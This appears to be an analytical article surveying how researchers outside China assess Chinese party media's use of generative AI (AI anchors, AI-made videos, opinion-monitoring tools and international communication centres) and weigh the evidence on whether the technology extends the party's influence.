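# How China-watchers assess party media's use of generative AI for propaganda

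## Party media, the people who study them, and how AI came in

Party media are the news outlets that the Chinese Communist Party or its propaganda departments own or supervise. They range from Xinhua, the national news agency, to provincial and city newspapers and broadcasters. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many have adopted generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. They use it for computer-generated newsreaders, short films and scripts aimed at foreigners. A fairly small group of researchers outside China follows this work. They disagree about whether AI gives the party more influence over how people talk about China, or mainly more material. Some also suspect that the news and video matter little compared with the text from which Chinese AI systems learn.

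### Who runs the outlets

English-language writers often call these outlets "state media". Several formally belong to the government, though in practice little separates the government from the party. The State Council Information Office publishes China Daily, the main English-language newspaper. David Bandurski, director of the research group China Media Project (CMP), describes the office as essentially the same as the party's Central Propaganda Department. *Centralization+*, a CMP study by Haime, Lu and colleagues of how China addresses foreign audiences, says the department absorbed the office in 2014. In 2018, the leadership merged China Central Television (CCTV), China National Radio and China Radio International into China Media Group, directly under the same department. People's Daily is the party's flagship newspaper. Xinhua is a state agency by name, but Haime and colleagues count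 it as part of the same party-led network.

Provincial and city media follow the same pattern. Shaanxi Radio and Television Group is under the propaganda office of the provincial party committee, and the party committee of Guyuan, a small north-western city, publishes the daily paper there. Xi Jinping stated the principle in February 2016, when he said that media must be "surnamed Party". According to the glossary Decoding China, he also argued that journalism that serves the party already serves the public, because the party by definition struggles on behalf of the people.

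Party control still leaves some room for critical reporting. In March 2025 the Southern Metropolis Daily, a commercial paper inside a state-run group in Guangdong, gave its front page to thallium contamination in a river in neighbouring Hunan. Bandurski called such coverage rare.

### What the party asks of them

The central policy is public opinion guidance, which means steering what people read and think by promoting approved messages as well as censoring others. It dates from 1989. That May, during the student protests, the party secretary Zhao Ziyang told propaganda officials to "open things up just a bit". After the crackdown of June 4, the party blamed his looser press policy for spreading the unrest and ordered the media to "uphold correct guidance of public opinion". Under this policy, according to Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion*, media must reject news that is not in the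 party's interest, explain the party's policies, and persuade the public where it disagrees. In 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, extended the duty of "correct guidance" to ordinary users of chat groups.

The distinction between censorship and guidance matters for anyone who tests an AI system. In *Guided Intelligence*, a CMP report on Chinese AI and the global information space, Colville, Yang and colleagues complain that most early testers of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek asked about the Tiananmen massacre, got a refusal, and concluded that they had found the problem. A tester who looks only for this kind of censorship will miss guidance, which is the choice of what to include when the system does answer.

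"Positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content that supports its goals, entered propaganda policy in 2013. That January Lu Wei, then Beijing's propaganda chief, called for more of it online, which China Media Project reads as code for tighter controls on dissent. Quartz's *What do Chinese authorities want?* explains that critics of the government are said to spread "negative energy". In March 2026 the internet regulator co-organised a forum in Zhengzhou on using "digital intelligence" to produce and spread positive energy, and a People's Daily Online commentary afterwards suggested that AI could help in "adding warmth" to such content. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) found no sign there of the worries about accuracy and trust that dominate such discussions elsewhere.

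Abroad, the party wants discourse power (*huayuquan*), its name for the ability to set the terms in which China and the world are discussed. Xi treats the lack of it as a historic grievance. He says Mao ended foreign aggression and Deng ended hunger, but China still faces the "suffering of criticism" from the West. The party seeks discourse power through external propaganda (*waixuan*), messaging for foreign audiences that officials also call international communication. The results have long disappointed its sponsors. The scholar David Shambaugh estimated spending at about $10 billion a year around 2008, yet Haime and colleagues describe a consensus by late 2012 that the centralised model was not working. Chu Yin, a Chinese professor, blames "external propaganda becoming internalized", meaning that messages for foreigners simply repeat what the party tells people at home.

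Xi responded by enlisting the provinces. An international communication centre (ICC) is a provincial or city body that makes and spreads external propaganda. The first opened in Chongqing in 2018. A typical ICC works under the local propaganda office, draws on the staff of a local newspaper or broadcaster, and runs accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and X, all of which China blocks. Those accounts generally show no sign of state involvement. The centres also court foreign journalists and appoint foreign residents as "ambassadors". Some target particular regions, with Guangxi's focusing on Southeast Asia and Heilongjiang's on Russia and South Korea.

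It is unclear how many centres exist. Bi Yantao, a professor at Hainan University, counted 221 in August 2025, while CMP could document 149 that November. Both found 40 at provincial level, so nearly all of the gap is among city, county and smaller centres, where Bi counts 165 and CMP 90. The gap may partly reflect different views of what counts as a centre. When the district of Linchuan opened one and boasted of its social media "matrix", Bandurski searched foreign platforms for the accounts and found none. He suggested that the centre might be mostly symbolic.

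### The China-watchers

Much of what outsiders know about party media and AI comes from the China Media Project, which the journalists Qian Gang and Yuen-ying Chan started at the University of Hong Kong in 2004. The project is now based in the United States and has a research hub in Taipei. Its site Lingua Sinica is an interactive map of media outlets and Chinese media activity around the world, and since spring 2026 it has also logged AI agreements and forums. David Bandurski, who has been with the project since its first year, co-edited a book on investigative journalism in China and tends to compare new propaganda initiatives with the freer press of the 2000s.

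CMP's oldest method is close reading of party language. Bandurski searches a database of hundreds of Chinese newspapers for phrases such as "transmitting positive energy to society," on the theory that a phrase appears more often in the official press when the leadership wants it to. This is decent evidence of what the party intends, but it gives little indication of what anyone achieved. The project's researchers also trace ownership, which lets them show that a cheerful regional video brand belongs to a propaganda office.

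The third habit is to try the products, and Alex Colville is the main figure here. He reported from Beijing between 2019 and 2022, has some training in coding, and led the research for *Guided Intelligence*. By August 2026 he had moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, which lists him as China AI analyst (*Alex Colville*). At CMP he tried a People's Daily AI model trained on Xi's speeches, and in *China Chatbot 10* he described the trial as "a catastrophic spin". The later tests were more careful. Colville and colleagues open a fresh chat for every question, keep the settings that control randomness constant, and repeat a question three times if the first answer leaves doubt. They usually run a model on their own machine or through an outside host, because a company's own website adds more filtering. They call the work qualitative, which is fair, since three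 tries can establish that a model gives the party line but not how often ordinary users will meet it. The tests also don't measure whether readers believe the answers.

Governments with a stake in the subject fund some of this research. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body, funded both *Centralization+* and *Guided Intelligence*, though the authors take responsibility for the contents. Jordyn Haime, a journalist in Taiwan who writes on media and geopolitics, worked on both. At ASPI, Robin, Attrill and colleagues (2025) examined AI in China's wider system of political control in *The party's AI*. The Human Rights Foundation supported that work, as it discloses in *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025). Robin and colleagues thank Colville, then still at CMP, for sharing his expertise in testing models, so agreement between ASPI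 and CMP on that subject is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Heidi Hanhijärvi writes for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, an international expert body in Helsinki. Hanhijärvi (2026) compares Chinese and Russian practice in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*. The analyst Yaqiu Wang studies the models themselves. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the models carry the party's information controls wherever people adopt them. Tuvia Gering, a researcher on Chinese foreign policy and a CMP contributor, edits *Discourse Power*, a newsletter of Chinese commentary named after the party's own term.

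### A few technical terms

A language model is an AI system that learns patterns from a large body of text, called the training corpus, and produces text in reply to a prompt. It works by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, so its phrasing and its picture of the world come largely from that corpus. If the corpus contains a great deal of Xinhua and very little Human Rights Watch, the model will tend to describe things the way Xinhua does.

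Developers can adjust a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model to write legal letters or to write favorably about the government. Fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch, but it does not reliably erase what the model already learned.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can build on by downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Colville and colleagues note that most Chinese models called "open source" are really open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data. An outsider can therefore query such a model at length without seeing the data it was trained on.

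### From typed scripts to written ones

Party media were using AI years before generative AI reached the public. Xinhua set up "Media Brain", an AI newsroom system meant to assist at every stage of reporting. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What Happens When China's State-run Media Embraces AI?* discussed the system as a possible accelerant for propaganda. In November 2018, Xinhua and the search company Sogou presented two AI anchors, one speaking English and one Chinese. These were presenters with AI-generated faces and voices that read out scripts from Xinhua. The English one said in its first broadcast that "texts will be typed into my system". The World Economic Forum's *This Chinese news agency has two new AI anchors* reports that Sogou spent three weeks modelling each anchor on a real newsreader.

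The party and the State Council officially encouraged media to use AI in September 2020, when they issued a joint guideline on merging old and new media. Accounts differ on how large a role it gave AI. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to promote media convergence* (2020) mentions AI in half a sentence, alongside 5G and big data. China Media Project describes Central Committee opinions of that year, apparently the same document, as urging media to use AI to improve their content, find new ways of telling the news and get the party's messages into outlets at home and abroad.

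Cai reported in *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'* that, after ChatGPT appeared, the newspaper of the Central Party School urged propaganda officials to use similar tools to "guide international discourse" while checking the output more strictly. Colville's trial of Zhongke Wenge, a company whose clients include Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV, shows the difference from 2018 most clearly. He asked its system for an English video script about Chongqing's electric cars "to impress Americans", and it returned a complete script with camera directions. A separate tool supplied an AI anchor that would read whatever he typed, and he had a finished video in under 15 minutes.

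The anchor in that test did much the same job as Xinhua's had, but generative AI also wrote the news and created the pictures and video from a short instruction. So viewers can't tell from the label "AI anchor" whether a person or an AI wrote the news. CCTV went further in March 2024, during the annual sessions of the legislature, with AI versions of its financial presenters that answered viewers' questions in real time.

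By the end of June 2024, eleven major outlets had opened studios for AI-generated content or joined partnerships to produce it and develop language models, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Hype Gets a Reality Check* (2024). Some of these ventures produced little. In February, CCTV used its own model for a series of AI videos that stopped after six of the promised 26 episodes. Shanghai's broadcaster had made five videos in five months. But a small international communication center (ICC) in the city of Weifang was putting out weekly bulletins with a lifelike AI anchor supplied by China Daily, which suggests how a central outlet can supply the technology to places that couldn't build it themselves.

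During the 2025 Spring Festival holiday, an AI anchor called Xiaoyu presented the whole of Hangzhou's main television news programme. Xiaoyu is a copy of the human host Liu Yuchen, who said that capture sessions that once took hours now took five to ten minutes. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Hangzhou news program adds AI-generated hosts*, call it the first news programme in China with AI hosts throughout. They were writing for China Daily, so this is one party outlet praising another. They describe in some detail how the company copied Liu's face and voice, but they don't mention who wrote the bulletin.

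## The case that AI extends the party's reach

External propaganda takes a lot of labour. Somebody has to follow what foreigners say about China, draft a reply in their language, find a presenter, post the result and check whether anyone watched. A national broadcaster has staff for all this, but a city ICC that borrows a few people from the local newspaper may not. From the party's point of view, the case for AI is that software now does enough of each job for even a small propaganda office to publish steadily, and that it also helps the office learn more about its audience.

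Colville's "What Does the Party Stand to Gain from AI?", a study of Zhongke Wenge published by China Media Project, shows the whole process in the most detail. Denton (2024) announced the article on *MCLC*, a mailing list on Chinese literature and culture, on 30 January 2024. ChatGPT had then been out for fourteen months, so Colville's statement that it came out "just over two years ago" must be a slip. The tools Colville tried are now almost three years old, and today's versions are probably a good deal better.

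### From monitoring to measurement

Zhongke Wenge says its monitoring system collects material in 42 languages from Chinese and foreign media and from prominent individuals. It alerts clients when discussion of China turns awkward and recommends ways to "tell China's story well", Xi's standard formula for external propaganda. The company aims the system at officials and state media who have trouble "guiding international public opinion". In principle, an editor in Chongqing could learn that American commentators were attacking Chinese electric cars even if nobody in the office read English. But Colville reports no test of how well the system handles any of these languages.

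He did test the next two steps, scripting and presenting, with the electric-car video that took him under 15 minutes. He typed one request in Chinese and got back an English script with suggested camera shots, so a user needed neither English nor filming experience. Users could also choose the AI anchors' voices and gestures.

This is good evidence about production because an outsider did it himself. But Colville did not need a superior to approve the script, whereas an ICC under a propaganda office does. He also did not need to check the script's claims about the cars. A real bulletin would take longer to reach the public.

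The ICC handles publication. Zhongke Wenge lists iChongqing, part of the city's ICC, as a client. AI anchors present iChongqing's anti-American explainer videos on its app, Bridging News, and China Media Project found one of those anchors on Zhongke Wenge's website. That match is stronger evidence than the client list, since companies often exaggerate whom they work for. The app had passed 100,000 downloads on Google Play by then, which isn't many for an outlet aimed at a global audience.

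The last step is to measure the response. Zhongke Wenge and Xinhua built a "News Statistics Monitor" that shows how often outlets at home and abroad have republished an article, how many likes it got on the messaging app WeChat and how many comments it drew online. Zhongke Wenge also built a "People's Public Opinion Cloud" with People's Daily. According to the newspaper, provincial media use it to find news leads, and local police use it to spot "sensitive data" and trace its source. Colville thinks the tools are new because they put foreign opinion and large-scale data on one platform that any official or editor can open. Editors can see which stories spread and order more like them.

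Party media have been asking for this kind of targeting. Cai reports in *Beijing's official messaging needs AI, algorithms to counter Western media* that People's Daily gave a full page to experts who wanted AI to make overseas campaigns more "precise".

Colville found the anchors "unsettling" and took them as a sign of how hard it is to manufacture creativity, or the "lovable" image that Xi wants for China. But he thought the real gain was in the quantity of positive messages and in the feedback, which could help clients write messages "more likely to win hearts and minds abroad". The two gains support each other, because if a video takes a quarter of an hour to make, an ICC can make twenty bad ones and learn from whichever does best.

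He also worried about who else might use the tools, since any WeChat user could make a video with them and the videos had no marker showing their origin. That January, other investigators had found at least 100 YouTube videos with AI-generated content about a 300-page book of disinformation on Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. Users were sharing some of them 100 times a minute. Colville makes clear that nobody has tied those videos to Zhongke Wenge. But they suggest that cheap video tools can spread pro-Beijing messages without any party outlet appearing on screen.

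### How much cheaper?

The savings figures in Colville's article come from Zhongke Wenge, which sells the software. The company says it saved Xinhua's statistics department 10 million yuan and that its tools cut production times at news companies by 15 per cent. The second figure is surprisingly modest beside the 15-minute video. If it is accurate, most of a newsroom's time goes on work the software doesn't do.

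Better figures appeared when the company sold shares in Hong Kong in June 2026. Zhongke Wenge's *聆訊後資料集*, its draft prospectus, reports 39 media and communications customers in 2023, 67 in 2024 and 102 in 2025. Average revenue per customer fell over those years from about 1.95 million yuan to 1.19 million. Either prices dropped or the newer customers are smaller, and both would fit the idea that the technology is spreading from central outlets to local ones. The company also installed its systems faster, with the average time from contract to accepted delivery across all sectors falling from 185 days to 80. Some of the media customers may not be party media. The figures are also the company's own, though false figures in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

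Customers may not be paying the full cost. Cheng reports in *Wenge AI gears up for Hong Kong IPO* that the company had net losses of about 583 million yuan over three years, and that its state-backed investors include a media fund managed by CCTV. The company earns a healthy margin on what it sells, but not enough to pay for its research and overheads. So investors, some of them arms of the state, have been covering part of the cost of cheaper propaganda. It is also unclear how many clients were satisfied. Only about 55 per cent of the company's 2024 customers, in all sectors, stayed in 2025, although those who did spent much more.

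The commercial market is a better guide to the cost of AI video than any party outlet, because private producers are spending their own money. CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026) reports that AI generated more than 95 per cent of China's new microdramas, very short serials, in the first quarter of 2026, up from close to zero a year earlier. Propaganda offices can probably save money with AI video too.

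### China Daily's "action tool"

Qu Yingpu, president and editor-in-chief of China Daily, argues in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, that AI is changing from a "cognitive tool" that helps state media understand foreign audiences into an "action tool" that reaches them. Bandurski, who analysed the essay for China Media Project (2026), takes this to mean mainly responding quickly to breaking news, with videos made and timed for the greatest effect.

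His clearest example dates from 23 January 2026. The White House posted an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump walking beside a penguin in Greenland, which revived the quarrel over his wish to acquire the territory. China Daily answered the same day with an AI-generated video, "I Don't Care", in which a cackling Uncle Sam appears to a song with that refrain. The video also mentions tariffs and American threats against Iran. Both posts were public, so the claim of speed doesn't depend on China Daily's word. An animated music video used to take longer than a day to produce, unlike a newspaper cartoon.

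The other example is a response to the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would put Japan in an "existential crisis". China Daily's AI Inspiration Studio replied with "The Ghost of Militarism Will Only Lure Japan Into the Abyss", which mixed animated political cartoons with AI-generated images. China Daily claims more than 70 million views for it, a much bigger number than in the first example. The figure comes from the newspaper's social responsibility report for 2025. Every Chinese outlet has to use this annual report to show how it has met its duties, including political ones, so it has every reason to include its largest number.

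Qu wants to use AI for more than video, by merging the paper's print, web and social media operations into one production system that uses AI throughout. He mentions a "digital employee" called Yuanxi, which is an AI-generated persona, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. China Daily hired Tencent Cloud in 2024 to build an agent system that would automate both news production and content review. Xinhua has since launched its own agent, Xinhua Yudian. If automated review works, it could shorten the review step, which Colville's 15 minutes did not include.

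The essay also deals with distribution, where much external propaganda has failed. Qu calls for partnerships with ministries, think tanks and universities abroad. China Daily already leads a South and Southeast Asian Media Network, launched with the ICC in Yunnan in January 2024. State media say more than ninety Chinese and foreign organisations have joined and promised to share content. Bandurski points out that such networks can carry the videos the AI studio makes. A foreign newspaper that runs a China Daily video shows it to people who might never visit China Daily. Qu is optimistic about this approach, but Bandurski doubts whether China's political culture can be as nimble as its software.

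### CCTV's Iran animation

The most successful example so far may be a five-minute, AI-generated CCTV cartoon about the war in Iran, made in the style of a classic martial arts film. A white eagle in royal dress, representing the United States, laughs wickedly and sends his army against a group of Persian cats in black cloaks. The cats lose their leader, vow to fight on and close a vital trade route. The Associated Press described the cartoon in an April story, which The Star published as *China’s state media turns to social media and AI* (2026). The cartoon went viral in China, where viewers praised it for making a complicated war easy to follow.

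Andrew Chubb of Lancaster University, who has studied political propaganda, told the agency that the film was "hardly even like propaganda" and seemed closer to historical fiction. His comment is about craft, but it helps explain why the format might work, since people who would stop reading a People's Daily editorial after a sentence may watch a five-minute film about fighting cats. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China & Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that whatever one thinks of the format, the message "clearly resonates with increasingly larger audiences". Shi Anbin, a professor at Tsinghua University, also expects AI "infotainment" to be better at persuading young people around the world.

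There were earlier signs of improvement. In City AM's *Guerrilla influencers and AI news anchors*, Ruby Osman reviewed *Fractured America*, a series of AI-generated shorts from CGTN, CCTV's international arm. She found it uneven and at times bizarre, yet "head and shoulders above the usual state media output", praise that partly reflects how weak that output usually is. In February and March 2026 Xinhua released AI videos about American power, featuring one bald eagle who sings that he'll get anything he wants and another who cages small birds for their security. Satire of a foreign government suits party media because they can be funny without any risk of mocking their own leaders.

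The Iran film drew more than a million views among English speakers in a few days after a user of X added subtitles and posted a copy. Making something that a stranger thought worth translating is a real achievement for a Chinese state broadcaster. But the views are little evidence of whether CCTV can reach foreigners on its own, or whether the ICCs and partner networks that are supposed to do it can.

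View counts also don't show that anyone changed their mind. A view may mean that somebody watched to the end, or that the video played for a few seconds while they scrolled past. The total doesn't separate people who already thought of America as a bully from people who came to think so, and those who already agree are probably the most likely to watch and share. China Daily's total of 70 million isn't broken down by country, so it could come largely from China, where most of the audience for a film against Japanese militarism would already agree with it. Wang Zichen's "resonates" rests on the same kind of evidence. To show persuasion, someone would have to compare the opinions of people who saw a film with those of similar people who didn't, preferably some weeks later.

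This also affects the feedback that Colville valued. Xinhua's monitor counts republications, likes and comments, so an outlet that orders more of whatever scores well will get better at producing things that people click on and partners reprint. Popularity and persuasion may go together, but the software can't show whether they do. If a partner that had promised to share content reprinted an article that none of its readers finished, the monitor would still record a success. Comments can also be critical, as when many commenters dismissed an army video about Taiwan as "AI slop".

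Still, a propaganda office can benefit from exposure without persuading anyone. Discourse power is about the terms of discussion, and an audience that has watched the eagle and the cats has at least seen the war presented in Beijing's terms. The Iran film, the Greenland video and the growth in Zhongke Wenge's customers are decent evidence that party media now produce more, respond sooner and sometimes hold people's attention.

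### Guidance at home

Inside China, party media face less competition because censors remove much of it. The hope there is that AI will make official messages less dull and help officials notice trouble early.

The Zhengzhou forum on positive energy, which the internet regulator co-organised in March 2026, was mostly about the first of these. Lingua Sinica describes sessions on how to make official and corporate messages go viral by giving them a more human touch. Speakers included the new media department of People's Daily, a popular Beijing Daily account, and the executive editor-in-chief of the social network Weibo. Robots appeared on stage with dancing children, and foreign influencers said that living in China had given them a more "authentic" picture of the country than headlines could.

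The People's Daily Online commentary on the forum also claimed that AI had "deeply penetrated" the work of mainstream media, from planning and newsgathering to editing and distribution. This is useful evidence of what the regulator wants and how firmly the big outlets and platforms have committed to it, but weak evidence that the technology works, since nobody at such an event has much reason to report failure.

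Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a leaked dataset of hundreds of gigabytes on an unsecured server in China. Colville examined a small part of it for China Media Project and found news articles and social media posts, mostly from February to December 2024, each with the same instruction to a language model. The model was told to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and to put the article into one of 38 categories, for use in "public opinion monitoring services".

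Many of the categories are routine, such as "culture" and "sports". Military information, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. "Social developments" covers social problems, people's livelihoods and emergencies, which are subjects that can provoke public anger. The only specific example in the list is Taiwan's political situation, under current affairs. Colville pasted the instruction and an article into Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, and it returned a category in a format that other software can read. The model sorts articles by subject without checking whether they are true. The sorting is not fully consistent, since stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under two different categories.

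Party media have long earned money by monitoring the public as well as by addressing it. This business, in which sorting articles was for years clerical work, grew quickly after 2007, when parents searching for their missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions. Anger spread online faster than the authorities could contain it, and state media, universities and private firms began selling local governments early warning of the next scandal. By 2013, People's Daily Online expected about 100 million yuan a year from this trade. Analysts could never keep up with everything posted online, and a language model that reads and sorts every post would remove much of that limit. An official who hears of a scandal within minutes has more time to choose between deleting the story and promoting another version of it.

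The Human Rights Foundation, summarising ASPI's research, says China's rules have created a market in which technology firms gain by making censorship cheaper, faster and less dependent on human reviewers. The dataset is consistent with this, but its origin is uncertain. The server had links to Baidu, and parts of Colville's article refer to "Baidu's dataset", but he says he could not confirm that Baidu was the source. He also doesn't know whether a company devised the 38 categories for its own use or regulators required them.

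## The case that political control and wary audiences limit the gain

China Daily could answer the White House's penguin within a day partly because mocking Donald Trump is usually safe for a Chinese editor. In the China Media Project article on the paper's AI studio, Bandurski expects everyone there to keep asking, "Is this OK?" He bases his doubts about the political culture on the conditions at the end of Qu Yingpu's essay, which allow media to use new technology only once it is "safe, reliable, and controllable", and only while keeping "a strict hold on the political direction".

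AI shortens the time between an idea and a finished video, but an editor who approves the wrong video faces the same consequences as before. Staff therefore still have good reason to propose the kinds of things their superiors have already accepted. If Bandurski is right, an outlet with AI will mostly make more of what it was already making. His evidence is the output, mainly one video. He has no account from inside the studio and no figures on how many ideas staff drop.

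### The army's Taiwan video

On 29 December 2025 the Chinese army's Eastern Theater Command began two days of exercises around Taiwan and released an AI-generated film to go with them. In *How the US and China Are Meme-ifying*, Nandkumar describes sharks that turn into submarines, honeybees that turn into drones, and a closing march of humanoid robots. Party media shared the film widely abroad. Bandurski counted fewer than 20,000 likes for it across the Facebook pages of CCTV and the Global Times and CGTN's YouTube channel, which together have 133 million followers and subscribers. Many YouTube commenters dismissed it as "AI slop", and one blamed "old men who don't have a clue".

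That is less than one like for every 6,650 followers, or about 0.015 per cent. But the 133 million is only a rough measure of the audience. Someone who follows both CCTV and the Global Times counts twice, some accounts are probably dormant or fake, and the platforms show a given post to only some followers. Bandurski also doesn't say how many likes these accounts usually get. The nearest comparison is iChongqing, which had 10 million Facebook followers in October 2025. Haime and colleagues found that only 63 of its 166 posts that month got more than 100 likes, which is one like for every 100,000 followers. If the army's total was close to 20,000, its film did much better than that. Foreign followers of party media seem to ignore nearly everything it posts, whether or not it was made with AI.

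Likes also don't count people who watched without approving, and some who saw the film follow no Chinese outlet. The Washington Times (2025) described the film's robot soldiers in a report on the first day of the drills. The army may not have wanted approval. Domino Theory's *China Seeks to Shape the Cross-Strait Battlefield Through Cognitive Warfare* treats another of the command's videos from those drills as psychological pressure on Taiwan, and a frightened viewer in Taipei would be unlikely to press "like". If a video is meant as a threat, ridicule is a worse sign than indifference, though YouTube commenters aren't a representative sample of the Taiwanese public.

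The other video was much more successful. The command set footage of its jets and ships to a bouncy pop song and titled it "So Close, So Beautiful, Go to Taipei Anytime", a play on a tourism slogan for Hebei province. Nandkumar reports that it received 96,000 likes on WeChat, against 3,000 for more ordinary clips of the same exercise, and 978,000 views on the video site Bilibili. Taiwan's major outlets picked it up immediately. The video apparently owed little to AI and a lot to someone who knew which joke was popular at the time. However, the two videos had different audiences, and Nandkumar acknowledges that censorship may explain why so few Chinese users objected. In Taiwan, FTV News found users doubting CCTV's supposed drone footage of Taipei and turning it into memes.

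The army had trouble with tone before this. In April 2025 the same command announced drills with a video full of imagery from the classic novel *Journey to the West*, some of it apparently taken from a video game. China Media Project's *War Games* (2025) compared the effect to a "testosterone-fueled game for adolescents". The AI-generated robots that the command used eight months later were similar in tone.

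### The anchors in Hunan

Audiences at home can object too. On 4 May 2026 Hunan Economic Television, a provincial channel, introduced two AI anchors called Sheng Sheng and Shuang Shuang on an official news programme, under the label "AI generated". Many viewers posted angry comments. They took the label to cover the news as well as the faces, and asked whether the station had replaced all its journalists. When the anchors returned on 6 May, the station used a longer label to explain that AI had generated the images but not the content. It said people still did all the reporting, writing and editing.

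China Media Project notes that the propaganda office of Hunan's party committee wholly controls the station's parent company, a fact the Chinese reports left out. The people who write the news therefore work under the office's orders. The project sees the episode as a problem of trust. It argues that viewers already distrust the news because it is so close to power. Now they also worry that the media will hand "even the appearance of human judgment" to machines and that journalists will lose their jobs.

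The worry about jobs has better support. Commenters raised it themselves, and Chinese media were promoting a related court ruling that month. A Hangzhou court had ordered a technology firm to pay more than 260,000 yuan to a man it demoted and then dismissed because AI could do his work. The distrust is more a matter of interpretation. Someone upset that a machine may have written the Hunan news presumably thinks better of the people who usually write it, even if they answer to a propaganda office. The project cites no survey or ratings, so it is unclear whether anyone stopped watching. Party media remain enthusiastic about artificial presenters. In November Xinhua (2026) unveiled what it calls the world's first bionic humanoid robot news anchors.

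A commercial case from that summer gives a better idea of what audiences will accept. Fang Taozi is the AI-generated star of a short drama, "The Girl Who Was Laid Off", which had more than 200 million views by late July. According to Lingua Sinica's *The Problem With Peach*, viewers objected when she advertised contact lenses and said she had worn them comfortably all day. "She doesn't even have eyes!" one user wrote, and the advertisement soon disappeared. Viewers had enjoyed a synthetic character until she vouched for something only a person could know. Newsreaders don't have to vouch for personal experience, but the foreign "ambassadors" whom ICCs appoint are useful because they can say they have lived in China and liked it, which an AI persona can't credibly say.

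The market for AI video has also become crowded. Lingua Sinica reports that more than 220,000 AI dramas came out in China in the first half of 2026, about 1,200 a day, and that 90 per cent of them failed to draw an audience. AI tools make video cheap for propaganda offices, but also for everyone competing with them for viewers.

### Writing for the boss

Ruby Osman made the argument about storytelling in City AM two years before Bandurski's article. She must have been writing in 2024, because she dates the fake newsreaders of "Wolf News" to "February last year", and Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023) covered them when they came to light. Osman expected AI to give party media better pictures and more natural English, but she doubted that it would help them make a case for China, because that requires them "to let go of control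 to gain control".

Chinese outlets cover their own country "constructively", looking for the good wherever possible. Foreigners who are used to a critical press find such coverage hard to believe. Osman cites Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the State Council Information Office, who argued in 2020 that China should admit to being 30 per cent backward as well as 70 per cent bright. But a journalist who writes about the backward 30 per cent takes a risk in a system that increasingly rewards "writing for an audience of one", the top leadership.

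Her technical examples are out of date, but her argument has held up well. The AI videos that have spread widely since then are mostly about American greed. Some of the best recent publicity for Chongqing came from the Nelk Boys, who are American video bloggers. Haime and colleagues note that the city's ICC has repackaged and reposted their viral videos.

The ICCs have the same problem with their superiors. Haime and colleagues describe the centres' growth as a political campaign, in which Xi called for action and officials everywhere had to be seen to respond. Bandurski, citing research by Thorne for the security firm Recorded Future, puts the number at more than 100 by the end of 2024. Bi Yantao counted about twice as many in August 2025. If a centre exists to impress superiors, opening it achieves much of that purpose. Shortly before Luoyang's ICC launched, a Swedish influencer who had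 featured in the city's external propaganda set up a Facebook page, which had four followers in December 2025.

Chinese scholars say some of this openly. In China Media Project's *China's Communication Centers Stumble* (2025), Bandurski discusses an article by Huang Dianlin and Cheng Bingshun in a journal published under the Central Propaganda Department. Huang and Cheng complain that regions with similar attractions produce nearly identical content, often on accounts named "Discover" plus the place name, and that staff trained in newspapers and television use social media like a broadcast. The communication centres judge themselves by followers, views and likes, so they can't tell whether they have changed anyone's attitude, and the result is "talking to oneself". The scholars recommend better coordination and measurement. Bandurski thinks these won't help much while the centres' true audience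 is their party superiors, which the scholars can't write.

Criticism from inside the propaganda system is fairly strong evidence that the faults are real, though the critics may also want bigger budgets to fix them. There are exceptions, such as ShanghaiEye, the brand of a Shanghai international communication centre, which claims 3.1 million overseas followers. China Media Project thought it too early to say whether such centres marked a real change.

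AI could help with the serious shortage of people who know foreign audiences. Even Shanghai has struggled to fill ICC jobs, and Haime and colleagues call AI anchors a "quick fix" that can't replace such people. That view may now be too pessimistic. A good language model in late 2026 can probably give better advice on what amuses American teenagers than most of the staff of a county propaganda office. But somebody in the office still has to dare to follow it. The centres' videos could also become even more alike, because the same tools given the same brief will tend to produce similar results.

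### Who answers local needs?

In *Supporting relevance*, a 2026 chapter about foreign aid to journalism, Bandurski argues that independent media have an advantage money can't buy, because they can earn trust by finding out what people in a particular place need to know. His examples include a Spanish-language health newsletter on WhatsApp and a voter guide that the Texas Tribune printed on magnets and gave out at community centres. He also mentions more awkward information, such as which hospitals treat patients without a bribe. An outlet that exists to promote good relations between two governments is unlikely to publish such information.

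The argument is plausible, but Bandurski doesn't show that any of these projects won readers away from Chinese media. Independent outlets are also struggling to seem relevant. He cites Reuters Institute research in which weekly online news use among young adults fell by 13 percentage points between 2015 and 2024. He also reports some Chinese success, citing Brazys and Dukalskis, who found in 2019 that local media wrote about China more favourably near an active Confucius Institute, one of the language and culture centres that China sponsors abroad. But a Kenyan journalist who went to Beijing on a fellowship said that if the aim was to influence his or her journalism, "they failed".

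Party media can also be relevant without being independent, at least at home. Stanford SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up* summarises a study by Lu, Pan and colleagues of more than 5 million videos that official accounts posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between June 2020 and June 2021. Local accounts posted more about ordinary people, firefighters and health workers, while central accounts posted more about ideology and the nation. The local videos got more likes, comments and shares, and central accounts did better when they reposted local material. The videos were posted before generative AI reached the public, and their audience was subject to China's censorship. The study supports Bandurski's view that relevance matters, but it also suggests that party media can achieve some relevance on subjects that embarrass nobody.

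### Cheap failures and occasional hits

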